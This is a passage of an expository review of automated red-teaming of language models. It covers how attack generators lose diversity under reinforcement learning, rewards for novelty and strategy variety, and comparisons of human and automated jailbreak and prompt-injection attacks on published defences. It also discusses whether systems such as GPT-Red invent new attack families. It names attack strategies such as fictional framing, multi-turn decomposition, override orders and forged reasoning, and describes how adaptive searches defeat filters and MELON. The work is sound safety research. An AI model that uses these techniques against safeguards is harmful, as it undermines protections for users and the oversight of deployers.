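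Generators can still narrow to a few kinds of attack even when they receive feedback during use. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that generators that search for strategies by trial and error have found a limited range of successful attacks. One system that stored successful tactics for reuse discovered only a few dozen new ones over many trials.

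### Attack Diversity Retention in three training runs

In June 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues reported that a generator's attacks became less diverse when it trained alongside its target. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Chris Tava of Microsoft tried to reproduce that loss with openly available models and a criterion chosen in advance. The generator was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the target was Phi-4-mini-instruct, a smaller Microsoft model. The judge was HarmBench's trained classifier.

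In each round of training, the generator wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 harmful goals from AdvBench, and GRPO updated it with a reward only for success. The generator then repeated this step once with new attacks. Next, the target trained to refuse attacks that had worked, and also trained on some harmless prompts to discourage it from refusing everything. Tava ran this procedure three times from different random starting points. Each run lasted 12 rounds, with 24 updates to the generator and 12 to the target, and the three runs produced 110,592 attacks.

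After each generator update, the generator wrote eight attacks on each of 26 development goals, which the training did not use. Tava scored these attacks against the original target, so that improvements in the trained target's defences would not affect the success rate. He defined Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) as

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

Here d_b(u) is the average distance between the embeddings of the attacks on goal b after u updates, and d_b(0) is the same average before training. Both sums include every goal with at least two valid attacks both before training and after u updates, 25 of the 26 goals. An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of their spread.

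A run counted as narrowed only if the entire 95% confidence interval for ADR was below 0.75 and the success rate on the first attack had risen by at least 10 percentage points. Tava also set limits on invalid attacks and on the target's refusals of harmless prompts, so that runs with a broken generator or an overcautious target would not be counted as narrowed.

| Run | ADR, round 4 | ADR, round 8 | ADR, round 12 | Round 12, matched for length | First-attack success, start to round 12 |
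|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4% to 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0% to 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0% to 77% |

All three runs met the criterion at round 12, and none did at round 4 or 8. Diversity did not fall steadily. In run 1, ADR rose to 1.41 after the first update, and in run 2 it reached 1.66 after the second. By round 4, run 1 was succeeding on 42% of first attacks with no loss of diversity, so the generator made much of its early progress before the narrowing began.

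The types of attack that succeeded also changed. An automatic procedure assigned each successful attack to the closest of seven families. Hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment, accounted for none of the untrained generator's 20 successes, 14% of the 541 in the first three updates, and 63% of the 5,616 in the last three. Over the same three stages, the share of requests for content in another format, such as a translation or a list, fell from 65% to 53% to 16%.

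The initial zero is weak evidence, because a family with a true share of up to about 14% could plausibly produce none of 20 successes. The rise from 14% to 63% is based on far more attacks. By the end, role play, disguised wording and false claims of authority together made up only about 2% of successes, so a test set built from these successes would barely include those three of the seven families.

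The runs collapsed in different ways. At the last update, hypothetical framing supplied 79% of successes in run 1 but only 32% in run 3, where three other families also had sizeable shares. ADR alone would not have revealed this difference, because it was almost the same in both runs (0.64 and 0.62). Tava later reanalysed the records and found that one of the runs had ended with a more even mix of families than it started with, but the average distance between attacks from the same family on the same goal had fallen from 0.208 to 0.130. Counting families would not have revealed this narrowing.

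Part of the fall in ADR may come from longer attacks. Average length grew 1.9-fold in run 1, 1.2-fold in run 2 and 2.1-fold in run 3, and the embeddings of longer attacks were closer together even before training. Comparing pairs of similar length reduces the loss from 37–39% to 28–32%. All three adjusted confidence intervals are below 1 but extend above 0.75, so the runs would have failed the study's criterion with this adjustment. Tava added the adjustment after completing the original design, and it is rough because most pairs in runs 1 and 3 were in the longest length group, which had no upper limit.

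The stopping point also favours the result. Tava ended training at round 12, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that the confidence intervals for all three runs were below 0.75. ADR fluctuated between updates. In run 1, it rose from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again. Stopping at a low reading can make a loss seem larger and more certain than it is. Using a new sample for the final attacks does not remove this bias, because the attacks came from the same generators and had the same goals.

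Tava had also set aside 208 AdvBench goals and 172 HarmBench goals for testing but never scored them, so the reported ADR values depend on the 26 development goals. The study is still good evidence that this generator narrowed under this training, though the size of the loss is less certain. Diversity on the 96 training goals fell by about a third, and each run became less diverse on at least 22 of the 25 comparable development goals.

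### Tracing the cause

Tava's follow-up compared three versions of the training, with one run of each. One trained the generator and target together as before, another kept the target fixed, and the third halved the generator's learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model.

With the target fixed, ADR fell to 0.496 after 12 updates, compared with 0.891 when both models trained. After 24 updates, the two versions were nearly equal, at 0.519 and 0.552. A changing target therefore seems to delay the collapse but not prevent it, at least when each target update is small. This is one reason to doubt that training against many defenders, as OpenAI did with GPT‑Red, would be enough on its own to prevent collapse.

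Halving the learning rate also delayed the loss of diversity. ADR was 0.995 after 12 updates and 0.705 after 24, but only 53% of the final attacks succeeded, compared with 84% in the standard version. Slower learning explains some of the preserved diversity. When Tava compared checkpoints at which 50% to 60% of attacks succeeded, average ADR was 0.71 at the halved rate and 0.87 in the standard version.

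The records suggest that the success reward is the most likely cause of the narrowing. In all 72 generator updates from the original three runs, successful attacks were more similar to each other than valid attacks were overall. In all three versions of the follow-up, attacks that most resembled an earlier success on the same goal succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than other attacks. The reward therefore favoured a narrower group of attacks from the start, and the generator was more likely to succeed if it stayed close to that group.

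Tava tracked this process using the first four words of each attack. In the standard version, the most common opening appeared in 7% to 16% of attacks midway through the first 12 updates and in 83% to 88% over the last four updates. Late in training, attacks with this opening succeeded 62% of the time and other attacks 52%. The generator had mostly stopped producing these other attacks, though they still worked about half the time. For much of that period, they had a negative average advantage, as expected from the GRPO formula for attacks that succeed less often than their group's average.

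GRPO gives lone successes a lot of weight, but they cannot explain the whole collapse in diversity. Groups with only one success supplied 45% to 66% of the positive advantage in the first three updates of the original runs, but less than 8% in the last three, when diversity was still falling. The attacks chosen for training were about as diverse as all valid attacks on the same goals, so an unrepresentative choice of examples does not explain the loss either.

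The cause of the narrowing is still not fully established. Tava did not change the reward, so the follow-up did not directly test whether a different reward would prevent the narrowing. In the original runs, the families most overrepresented among successes did not reliably grow in the next update. Certain attacks might have an advantage because the target is weak against them or because the judge favors them. A measure based on shared three-word phrases showed no comparable decline, but it was close to its maximum throughout, so it had little room to detect change.

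Each version was run only once, so chance could also explain some of the differences between them. The standard and fixed-target versions had identical settings for the first two updates, yet their ADR values already differed by 0.16. The gap of 0.395 after 12 updates is probably too large to be due to chance, but confirming smaller differences would require more runs.

One easy precaution is to save a copy of the generator before it narrows. After eight updates, the standard version could break 92% of the development goals within eight attacks, with an ADR of 1.105. Further training would have done little for testers who needed only one working attack per goal. It would have helped more if they wanted a high success rate per try, but the attacks would have become less varied.

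### Rewards for novelty

When rewarding success alone narrows a generator's output, developers can also reward variety. Hong and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a curiosity reward, which penalises a generator for attacks similar to those in earlier batches. In the same year, Samvelyan and colleagues used Rainbow Teaming, a search that repeatedly changes existing prompts to collect effective and varied attacks. Beutel and colleagues note that Rainbow Teaming requires people to specify more of what counts as variety.

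Beutel and colleagues first had a language model write many attack goals, each with its own test of success. They then trained a generator to make repeated attacks on the same goal and rewarded it for differing from its previous attempts. In one version, they removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal, so that the reward would favour differences in style instead of subject. The total reward was the product of the generator's scores for success, similarity to a given example, difference from earlier attempts and brevity, so a failed attack received a reward near zero however original it was.

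The table shows the results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over three training runs for each trained method.

| Method | Diversity | Style diversity | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction with one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success alone | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity reward (Hong and colleagues) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Separate goals and examples | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
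| Repeated attempts, overall difference rewarded | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Repeated attempts, difference in style rewarded | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The style reward recovered over half of the lost diversity while the success rate remained high. The curiosity reward recovered less, and its success rate had a reported spread of 42 percentage points between runs. Beutel and colleagues also read samples of the attacks and thought those from the curiosity method looked fairly uniform, despite its higher diversity score.

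The success rates in the table are partly misleading, even for the better methods, because they count any response that OpenAI's moderation system classed as harmful. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the target had done what the assigned goal specified, success fell to 15% for the method with separate goals and examples and to 3% for the methods with repeated attempts. The generators had mostly learned to get any harmful response from the target and ignore the assigned goal. The researchers also needed the brevity score because a generator could raise its diversity by adding irrelevant text.

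Part of this problem did not arise with prompt injection, because the goal-specific test was the only measure of success. The method with separate goals and examples raised the success rate from 2% to 32%, while diversity fell only from 0.23 to 0.21. Style diversity fell further, from 0.78 to 0.56. Giving a generator many separate goals can therefore preserve more of the variety in what it attacks than in its style of attack.

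Padmakumar and colleagues got a similar benefit from varied instructions. Training raised their best generator's average success rate on familiar goals from 34% to 85% and made its successful attacks only slightly less diverse, so greater success does not always require a large loss of variety. Among their trained generators, the more successful ones also tended to be more diverse.

They then added a reward for attacks that differed from a stored set produced by the untrained model. In one configuration, this slightly reduced success on familiar goals but increased success on new ones, and the successful attacks became more diverse than the untrained model's. In the configuration that had performed best without the extra reward, training collapsed and the generator rarely succeeded. The researchers suspected that different settings might fix the problem but lacked the computing power to check.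 Each result comes from a single run.

Another weakness of this reward is that a generator can move away from the stored attacks by repeating one unfamiliar pattern. Measured diversity improved in the configuration that worked, so this did not happen there, but the researchers could not identify any new features when they read the attacks.

### Rewards for using different strategies

Distance between embeddings is an indirect target for a reward, because it mostly reflects the subject of an attack. In one set of measurements by Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, changing the goal reduced the similarity between prompts by 0.370, while changing the strategy reduced it by only 0.068. Their generator writes attacks that unfold over several messages. During training, a language model labels the strategies in each message, and the generator earns more for strategies that are rare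 among the other attacks on the same goal:

Rᵢ = −Σ pᵢₖ ln p̄ₖ − 0.3 Hᵢ

Here pᵢₖ is strategy k's share of the labels in attack i, and p̄ₖ is its average share among the effective attacks in the group. Hᵢ is the entropy of attack i's own mix, so the last term favours attacks that concentrate on fewer strategies. If fictional framing has an 80% share in the group, an attack that uses only that strategy scores −ln 0.8, or about 0.2. An attack that uses only a strategy with a 5% share scores about 3.0.

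A second reward favours variety in content, such as characters, setting and format, measured from embeddings with the influence of the goal removed. An attack earns either diversity reward only if its effectiveness score is above a set threshold. Song and colleagues tested the parts of this design on 30 HarmBench goals, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target.

| Version of the training reward | Success per try | Diversity |
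|---|---|---|
| All parts included | 66.7% | 0.259 |
| No reward for varied strategies | 57.3% | 0.235 |
| No reward for varied content | 60.0% | 0.177 |
| No effectiveness threshold | 41.3% | 0.321 |

Removing the threshold gave the highest diversity score and the lowest success rate, because the generator could earn rewards for original attacks that barely worked. When Song and colleagues roughly doubled the weight of the diversity rewards, the share of goals broken within five tries also fell, from 93% to 73%. Removing the strategy reward lowered the success rate by nine percentage points, but with 30 goals and five attacks on each, that difference could be due to chance.

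Song and colleagues found better evidence that the generator used more strategies in a separate check, which labelled its successful attacks with an independent list of 397 strategies. Across equal numbers of successful attacks on GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the generator used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as SEMA, a similar generator trained only for success. The most common strategies differed between target models, so a generator that had narrowed to suit one target could miss weaknesses in another.

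The wider range of attacks did not always lower the success rate. CoFiBreak succeeded on 71% of AdvBench goals within ten tries against Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 24% for SEMA. Against GPT-5-mini, SEMA did better, at 27% compared with 20%. CoFiBreak was trained only against Llama-3.1-8B, so these results also show that its attacks can work on other models.

Developers can also control variety without changing the generator. Zymet and colleagues train a small separate model to choose the generator's instructions from a collection of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics. The model balances combinations that are predicted to succeed against those whose outcome is uncertain, and it cannot reuse a combination that has already worked. Over 10,000 tries against Llama-3-70B, random combinations succeeded 9% of the time. The model's choices succeeded 16% of the time with settings that favoured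 exploration and 45% with settings that favoured success. Zymet and colleagues report that their method also scored better than random choice on measures of diversity.

Both methods depend on existing lists of tactics. Zymet and colleagues took theirs from the internet, and CoFiBreak's strategy reward uses a list that stays fixed during training. Such rewards can keep a generator from abandoning the families on its list, but they give it no direct incentive to look for others.

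## Attacks that people find and generated sets miss

Testers can find strategy families that a generator lacks by having people attack the same targets and comparing which attacks succeed. Researchers have published several such comparisons since 2024, and their results differ on whether people or programs do better. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies allowed people and programs to do.

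### Long conversations against single messages

In 2024, people did far better than automated attacks against several new defences. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which experienced red teamers attacked four defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using 240 harmful goals from HarmBench. Up to three people worked separately on each goal, with at most 30 minutes each and no limit on messages. An attack counted only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o agreed that it had succeeded.

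The automated side used six existing methods with their default settings, each sending a single message. The researchers combined the six into an ensemble, which broke a goal if any one of them did. GPT-4o and a human reviewer also had to agree on each success.

| Defence | Automated ensemble | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% | 43.4 points |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% | 65.4 points |
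| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% | 19.6 points |
| CYGNET | 0% (from an earlier paper) | 70.4% | Not comparable |

Most of the difference probably comes from the length of the conversations. Of people's successful attacks on HarmBench goals, 91.6% took more than one turn. If that share was similar for each defence, people broke only about 6% of goals with a single message on the first three defences, while the ensemble averaged 29%. The 6% understates what people could have done, because someone who can keep talking has little reason to perfect the first message. Even so, the study is much stronger evidence that single-message tests miss multi-turn attacks than that programs are worse attackers than people. Li and colleagues did not test Crescendo, an existing automated multi-turn attack, because its code was not available.

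The released dataset, with sensitive material removed, contains 537 successful attack conversations and 2,912 prompts, an average of about 5.4 prompts per conversation. One common tactic was a series of requests that each looked harmless but together amounted to a harmful one. A generator that writes only standalone prompts cannot produce this kind of attack, however many it writes.

The automated results were also a poor guide to which defence was stronger. RR and LAT looked about equally strong against the ensemble, but people broke LAT on 75.4% of goals and RR on 51.7%. Some kinds of harm, such as harassment, were harder for the automated methods to elicit than for people. The red teamers also changed tactics to suit the target. One reported that a trick that had worked well against CYGNET was almost useless against LAT, where a different one worked.

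Another test used a model that had gone through machine unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge instead of teaching the model to refuse. On 43 biosecurity questions, people had a success rate 25.6 percentage points higher than the ensemble's. They spent 240 hours in total, chose which questions to attempt and had no time limit per question, so the result is not comparable with the HarmBench figures.

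### Fixed lists, adaptive programs and a prize competition

By October 2025, stronger automated attacks had closed much of the gap. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compared fixed attacks, automated adaptive attacks and human attackers on 12 published defences. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Some defences add protective instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some filter the model's inputs or outputs, and the rest rely on a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

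For jailbreaks, they trained an attacker by reinforcement learning. It could revise each attack over five rounds and start again 32 times. It was also given the methods section of the paper describing the defence. It succeeded on every HarmBench goal they tried against Circuit Breakers, a defence from the same 2024 paper as RR and CYGNET. The six methods in Li's ensemble had a combined success rate of 8.3% against RR. The new attacker also had more information, because its score depended partly on the probabilities the target assigned to particular words, which chatbot users normally cannot see.

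For prompt injection, the researchers used a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts and another model scored the results. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. They drew 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, which uses a program to check whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. The table compares the search with AgentDojo's fixed attack, a single template.

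| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 75% |
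| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a test that used only this template would have given the model a perfect score. The search broke the model in 47% to 81% of scenarios. The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks is larger and more consistent here than any difference between people and programs.

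The human attackers were more than 500 entrants in a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They wrote one injection at a time and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they did not know that a defence might be present. AgentDojo's program scored their attacks, and human judges settled appeals. The published rules contain no limit on submissions. The detailed results cover five defences, although a summary elsewhere in the paper lists eight that people attacked.

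On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testers cannot yet rely entirely on automated methods. However, the human result pools everyone who tried, while the search had one run per scenario. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. People also varied their effort between scenarios, so the comparison between individuals is rough.

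Most individual submissions in the competition failed. Their success rates are hard to interpret, partly because a prize for the shortest working attack on each challenge rewarded people for submitting trimmed versions of attacks that already worked. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without the Spotlighting defence and 43.7% succeeded with it. This difference seems more likely to come from a change in who was attacking, or in how often they repeated a success, than from the defence making the model weaker.

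### Results that favour automation

Six months earlier, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) had reported the opposite result in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a site where people practise attacking language models. In most of the 30 challenges, users had to extract a secret from a chatbot or from software connected to it. Many of the targets were older models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Users chose their challenges and how long to continue, and one user made 37,698 attempts. The site confirmed each success with a signed token, so judging errors were unlikely.

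Automated approaches succeeded in 69.5% of user-challenge pairs and manual ones in 47.6%. Only 1.97% of all individual attempts succeeded.

The "automated" label would cover a script that worked through a list of small variations, as well as language models that write attacks. Mulla and colleagues identified automated sessions mainly by their volume, speed and regularity, then used two language models to examine likely cases. Of the 347 pairs labelled automated, 187 also included manual sessions, so a person may have found the successful attack by hand. These mixed pairs succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the 160 purely automated pairs.

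The choice of challenges does not seem to explain the overall difference. The published table gives each challenge's manual success rate and the share of its users who automated. Based on these figures, if automated users had matched the manual rate on each challenge they chose, their expected success rate would be about 48%, almost the same as the actual manual rate. Two challenges have no manual successes and very few manual users. Without them, automation's advantage falls from about 21 percentage points to about 17. The researchers note that people are more likely to automate hard challenges, which would, if anything, make automation look worse.

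Skill and persistence are more serious problems. The study did not measure skill, but someone who can write an attack script probably has more relevant experience than the average user. Many users were casual. Half made 18 attempts or fewer, and 41% never solved a challenge. A user who gave up after five messages counted as a manual failure, while one who stayed long enough to write a script moved into the automated group. The comparison would therefore favour automation even if the scripts added nothing.

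Automated sessions also contained many more attempts. The paper gives averages of 472.5 for automated sessions and 8.0 for manual ones. The first figure must be wrong or cover only some sessions, because 868 automated sessions of that size would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total. If the manual average is correct, automated sessions averaged at most about 72 attempts, still nine times the manual average.

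One automated session succeeded on its 614th attempt, after repeated small changes to a database request. On a different challenge, a person working manually extracted the secret on the 12th attempt by disguising the request as a game. The study is good evidence that persistent, scripted search works on puzzles with a clear success signal, but much weaker evidence that a generator writes better attacks than a skilled person.

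More recent results on prompt injection also favour automation, though with a similar imbalance. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that the security firm Gray Swan runs. In the competition's first edition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Later that year, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reported that attacks reused from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

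The researchers' attacker still found working injections against models that had seemed robust to the human attacks. It runs teams of agents that share notes and their best attempts while they search. A program checks whether the target has made a specific tool call with almost exactly the right details. Every target model was less resistant to more capable attackers.

This comparison is between stored human attacks and a program that can adapt, so it reverses the advantage that people had in Li's study. The goals also differed, because people in the competition had to cause harm, while Kurakin and colleagues chose random actions that were not necessarily harmful. A model may perform a harmless action but refuse a dangerous one. The next section discusses OpenAI's report that GPT‑Red also outperformed human attackers.

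### Which gaps recur

The clearest gap is in long conversations. Newer generators such as CoFiBreak can write attacks over several messages, so testers can close much of this gap by using them. Prompt-injection tests have been slower to change. Dziemian and colleagues gave the attacker one injection and the agent one turn to respond, and they acknowledge that this leaves out attacks that build over several turns. Kurakin and colleagues likewise score only the model's next action after it reads the injection.

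Many tests also cover images poorly, although there is little evidence that people are better than generators at finding attacks that use them. HarmBench goals and AgentDojo scenarios, as used in the studies above, involve only text. Gray Swan's competition included eight scenarios in which an agent operated a computer from screenshots. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 16.2% of attempts in these scenarios, compared with 8.9% in scenarios with text-based tools. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 1.1% and 0.6%. A text-only test would have missed the setting in which both models were weakest. But most of the other models were more vulnerable in the text-based scenarios, and the competition did not compare people with generators. OpenRT's results, described earlier, show that automated methods can also attack through images when designed to.

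These studies provide almost no evidence about languages other than English. Li's red teamers were all native English speakers from the United States or Canada, so their results probably leave out many attacks that speakers of other languages would try. Nasr's automated search tried several languages, but the paper does not report how often each succeeded. Even a large set of English attacks, whether written by people or generated, cannot support a claim about a model's safety in other languages. Testing a model properly in another language would require fluent speakers to write and judge the attacks, because a translated English prompt may miss local slang or ways of disguising a request.

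There is better evidence that knowledge of a particular deployment helps attackers. In Nasr's tests on MELON with Llama-3.3-70B as the target, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how the defence worked and 95% with full knowledge of it. The attacker with full knowledge made its instructions depend on which of MELON's two runs was processing them. In this case an automated attacker could use the extra information once it was supplied. A stored set of general-purpose prompts contains no such information about the system under test.

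The setting also affects which strategies work. Dziemian and colleagues ranked strategies separately for tool-using, coding and computer-use agents, and only one strategy was in the top three for more than one setting. People in the competition could see the conversation leading up to the injection and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less, so the results are closer to an upper limit for attacks of this type than to an estimate of everyday risk. But an employee or a regular customer might know enough to write an attack that fits the system's normal work.

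Harms that nobody thought to list are the hardest gap to study. Li's red teamers had a list of harmful goals, and competitors in the two prompt-injection contests had to cause a specified action. People could invent new ways to reach a goal, but they earned nothing for discovering a harm outside the list, so these studies cannot show how many unlisted harms people would find.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the lists are incomplete. For example, the benchmarks that Iyer and colleagues examined do not test for service disruption. Kurakin and colleagues point to harms that emerge only from a combination of steps. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine administrative tasks, but together they can amount to a ransomware attack. A test that looks for one obviously harmful action could record every step as safe. To find these harms, some testers probably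 need to work without assigned goals and examine the effects of a whole session.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The main comparisons gave people and programs different resources and counted success in different ways.

| Study | People | Automated attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Up to three per goal, 30 minutes each, many messages | Six methods, one message per attack | People broke 20 to 65 points more of the goals |
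| Nasr and colleagues | All competitors pooled | One search run, up to 800 queries | People broke 100% of shared scenarios, the search 69% |
| Mulla and colleagues | Individual users who chose their own effort | Individual users with scripts, some also working by hand | Automation solved 69.5% of user–challenge pairs, manual work 47.6% |

The number of attempts alone can determine whether people or an automated search appears more successful. Pooling many people's attempts raises the success rate per goal, just as allowing more tries does, and a single run of a search lacks that advantage. Nasr and colleagues expect that their search would improve considerably with several independent runs.

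Automated attacks could outperform human red teamers if both had the same budget. Li and colleagues describe human red teaming as orders of magnitude more expensive than the automated attacks they used, and say that a comparison at equal cost might give different results. None of the three studies makes that comparison. An auditor with a fixed budget needs to know how many more failures each extra hour of human work or computing would reveal, and a single success rate does not show this.

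People and automated methods also had different access to the target. Two of the six automated methods in Li's study used the model's internal calculations, which the people could not see, but only the people could continue the conversation. In Nasr's tests on filters, the automated search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, while the human competitors did not know that a filter might be present. Their success with less information about the filter suggests an advantage that the pooled figures alone do not show, although they could also watch the agent's reasoning.

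Attack success rates can depend heavily on whether attempts or challenges are counted. In Gray Swan's competition, only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but people broke 13 of the 37 scenarios (35.1%). Mulla's results change just as much when counted by challenge, as in Nasr's pooled comparison. Manual users together solved 28 of the 30 challenges, and users of automation together solved 29. Automation's advantage of about 22 points shrinks to one challenge, although the manual group was also much larger.

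The number of successful attacks is also a poor guide to the number of ideas behind them. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 successful attacks that one person had made from a single template, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A generator that missed this template would have missed 63 attacks in the data set but only one strategy. If that person had not entered, the template might not have appeared in the competition either.

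A study could directly measure what generated sets miss by sorting human and generated attacks on the same targets into the same strategy families. These studies made only part of that comparison. Li and colleagues labelled the tactics in people's successful conversations but not in the automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues describe the range of strategies that their search tried but give no matching account for the human competitors. The studies' success rates show that people sometimes break targets that a program does not, but not how many of those successes came from a strategy that the program never tried.

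## Whether generators invent new kinds of attack

Generators can try far more versions of a known idea than people have time for, but it is harder to establish whether they can produce a new idea. In July 2026, OpenAI claimed that an early version of GPT‑Red had discovered a new class of attack. Outside researchers then pointed out that they had found a very similar one at about the same time.

### Three levels of novelty

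An attack can be new in its wording, in the way it combines known ideas, or in the strategy family it belongs to. Checking each kind of novelty requires a different record of earlier attacks and a different date for comparison.

| What is new | Example | Record to compare it with | Date that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | A known attack in other words | The prompts in the test suite and in the target's training data | The day testers add it to the suite |
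| Combination | Fictional framing together with disguised wording | A catalogue of strategies and of how attackers have combined them | The catalogue's last update before the attack |
| Strategy family | An attack that works by an idea no earlier attack used | Everything researchers, companies and attackers knew, published or not | The day of the discovery |

Generators can easily produce new wording, which can still expose a target that learned to refuse one phrasing and not another. They can combine known strategies almost as easily. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts in Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition into 27 strategies and found that each attempt used about four on average. There are 17,550 ways to choose four strategies from 27, so an attacker can easily produce an unrecorded combination without inventing a new strategy.

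It is hardest to prove that an attack belongs to a new family, because companies and criminals keep many attacks secret. A developer can show at most that nobody had published the idea by a certain date. An idea that is new to the person or program that finds it may already be known to someone else. Whether an attack counts as a new family also depends on how broadly testers define families, since a detailed list may separate two attacks that a coarser one groups together.

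### Recombination and feedback

The case against invention is that no step in producing attacks adds an idea that was not already in the generator's training text or in what testers give it. A language model learns by predicting text, so it tends to write attacks that resemble those it has read about. Testers usually narrow its range further with seeds, examples or lists of tactics, all of which come from known attacks. Training that rewards success then reinforces whichever of these attacks work.

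Early results fitted this account. When OpenAI announced Beutel and colleagues' work in 2024, it wrote that automated red teamers often repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that did not work. Padmakumar and colleagues also could not identify any new features produced by the novelty reward described earlier.

One weakness of the argument is that training text describes fraud, espionage, legal loopholes and software bugs as well as attacks on language models. A confidence trick that nobody had tried on a language model could start a new family of attacks even if the trick were centuries old. Human red teamers also recombine old ideas, so a definition of invention that excludes recombination would exclude much of their work too. Two of the three most successful strategies in Gray Swan's competition were familiar forms of social engineering, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest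 that entrants may have converged on similar templates because they knew the same techniques.

A second reply is that feedback from the target model supplies information that no text contains. A newly trained model may have weaknesses that nobody has described, and each of its responses to an attack reveals a little about them. A search that keeps the helpful changes to a prompt can find attacks that the generator would almost never write on its own.

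Feedback can lead a generator to new attacks only where partial progress is visible. Suppose an attack needs three unusual features, and the generator includes each in 1% of its drafts, independently of the others. All three will appear together in about one draft in a million. If each feature makes the attack work slightly better by itself, a search can add them one at a time, in about 100 tries each, or 300 in total. If the features help only when all three are present, feedback can't guide the search, which still needs about a million tries.

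Testers can make an attacker model's partial progress easier to detect. According to OpenAI's paper, GPT‑Red often received the probabilities that the target model had assigned to the words of the target's response, as did the attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained. These probabilities can shift towards compliance while the target is still refusing. Real attackers may not have access to them, so some of the attacks GPT‑Red finds may be out of their reach.

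Before GPT‑Red existed, programs were already finding attacks that nobody would have written. Some search for a string of characters to add to a harmful request, changing the string piece by piece and keeping the changes that make a harmful answer more likely. The result is often gibberish, which no training text would contain. But people had the idea of adding a string and designed the search, so these programs find new prompts within a kind of attack that people invented. OpenAI notes that such methods often require access to the target's internals and don't transfer well to other models.

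OpenAI also measured the value of feedback, using an attacker with no special red-teaming training. The attacker made the same number of attempts either independently or in sequence, where it saw each response before writing the next attack. The sequential attempts broke more of the test cases, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. This is good evidence that feedback makes a search more efficient, but OpenAI did not examine whether the extra successes came from new families of attack.

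### Training against many defenders

GPT‑Red tests the case for feedback on a much larger scale. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it to attack a range of models, including GPT-5.5 itself. In each round, the training system selects a target, a task, a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, and a harmful goal. For example, the target's task might be to search a user's email, and the attacker's goal might be to make it send private data to a stranger.

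GPT‑Red can write files, run code, and send drafts to the target before submitting a final attack. It sometimes sees everything the target did in response. Only the final attack earns a reward, and automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a realistic outsider could not control. Training then updates both the attacker and the defender.

OpenAI describes a cycle in which the attacker finds a strategy, the defenders learn to resist it, and the attacker finds another. Early attacks were simple orders to ignore previous instructions, and more complex ones, including forged reasoning, appeared only later in training. In a smaller controlled experiment, later versions of the attacker were better at breaking nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker had kept what worked against earlier defenders as it adapted to new ones.

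In OpenAI's preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Training the attacker without updating the defender made it better against that defender but worse against others, and made collapse more likely. These observations agree with Tava's experiments, which also used one target, although OpenAI gives no measurements of the collapse.

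OpenAI's solution was to train the attacker against many defenders with different strengths. If ten targets each have a different weakness, an attacker that repeats one strategy earns rewards against only one of them. To earn more, it has to find each target's weakness.

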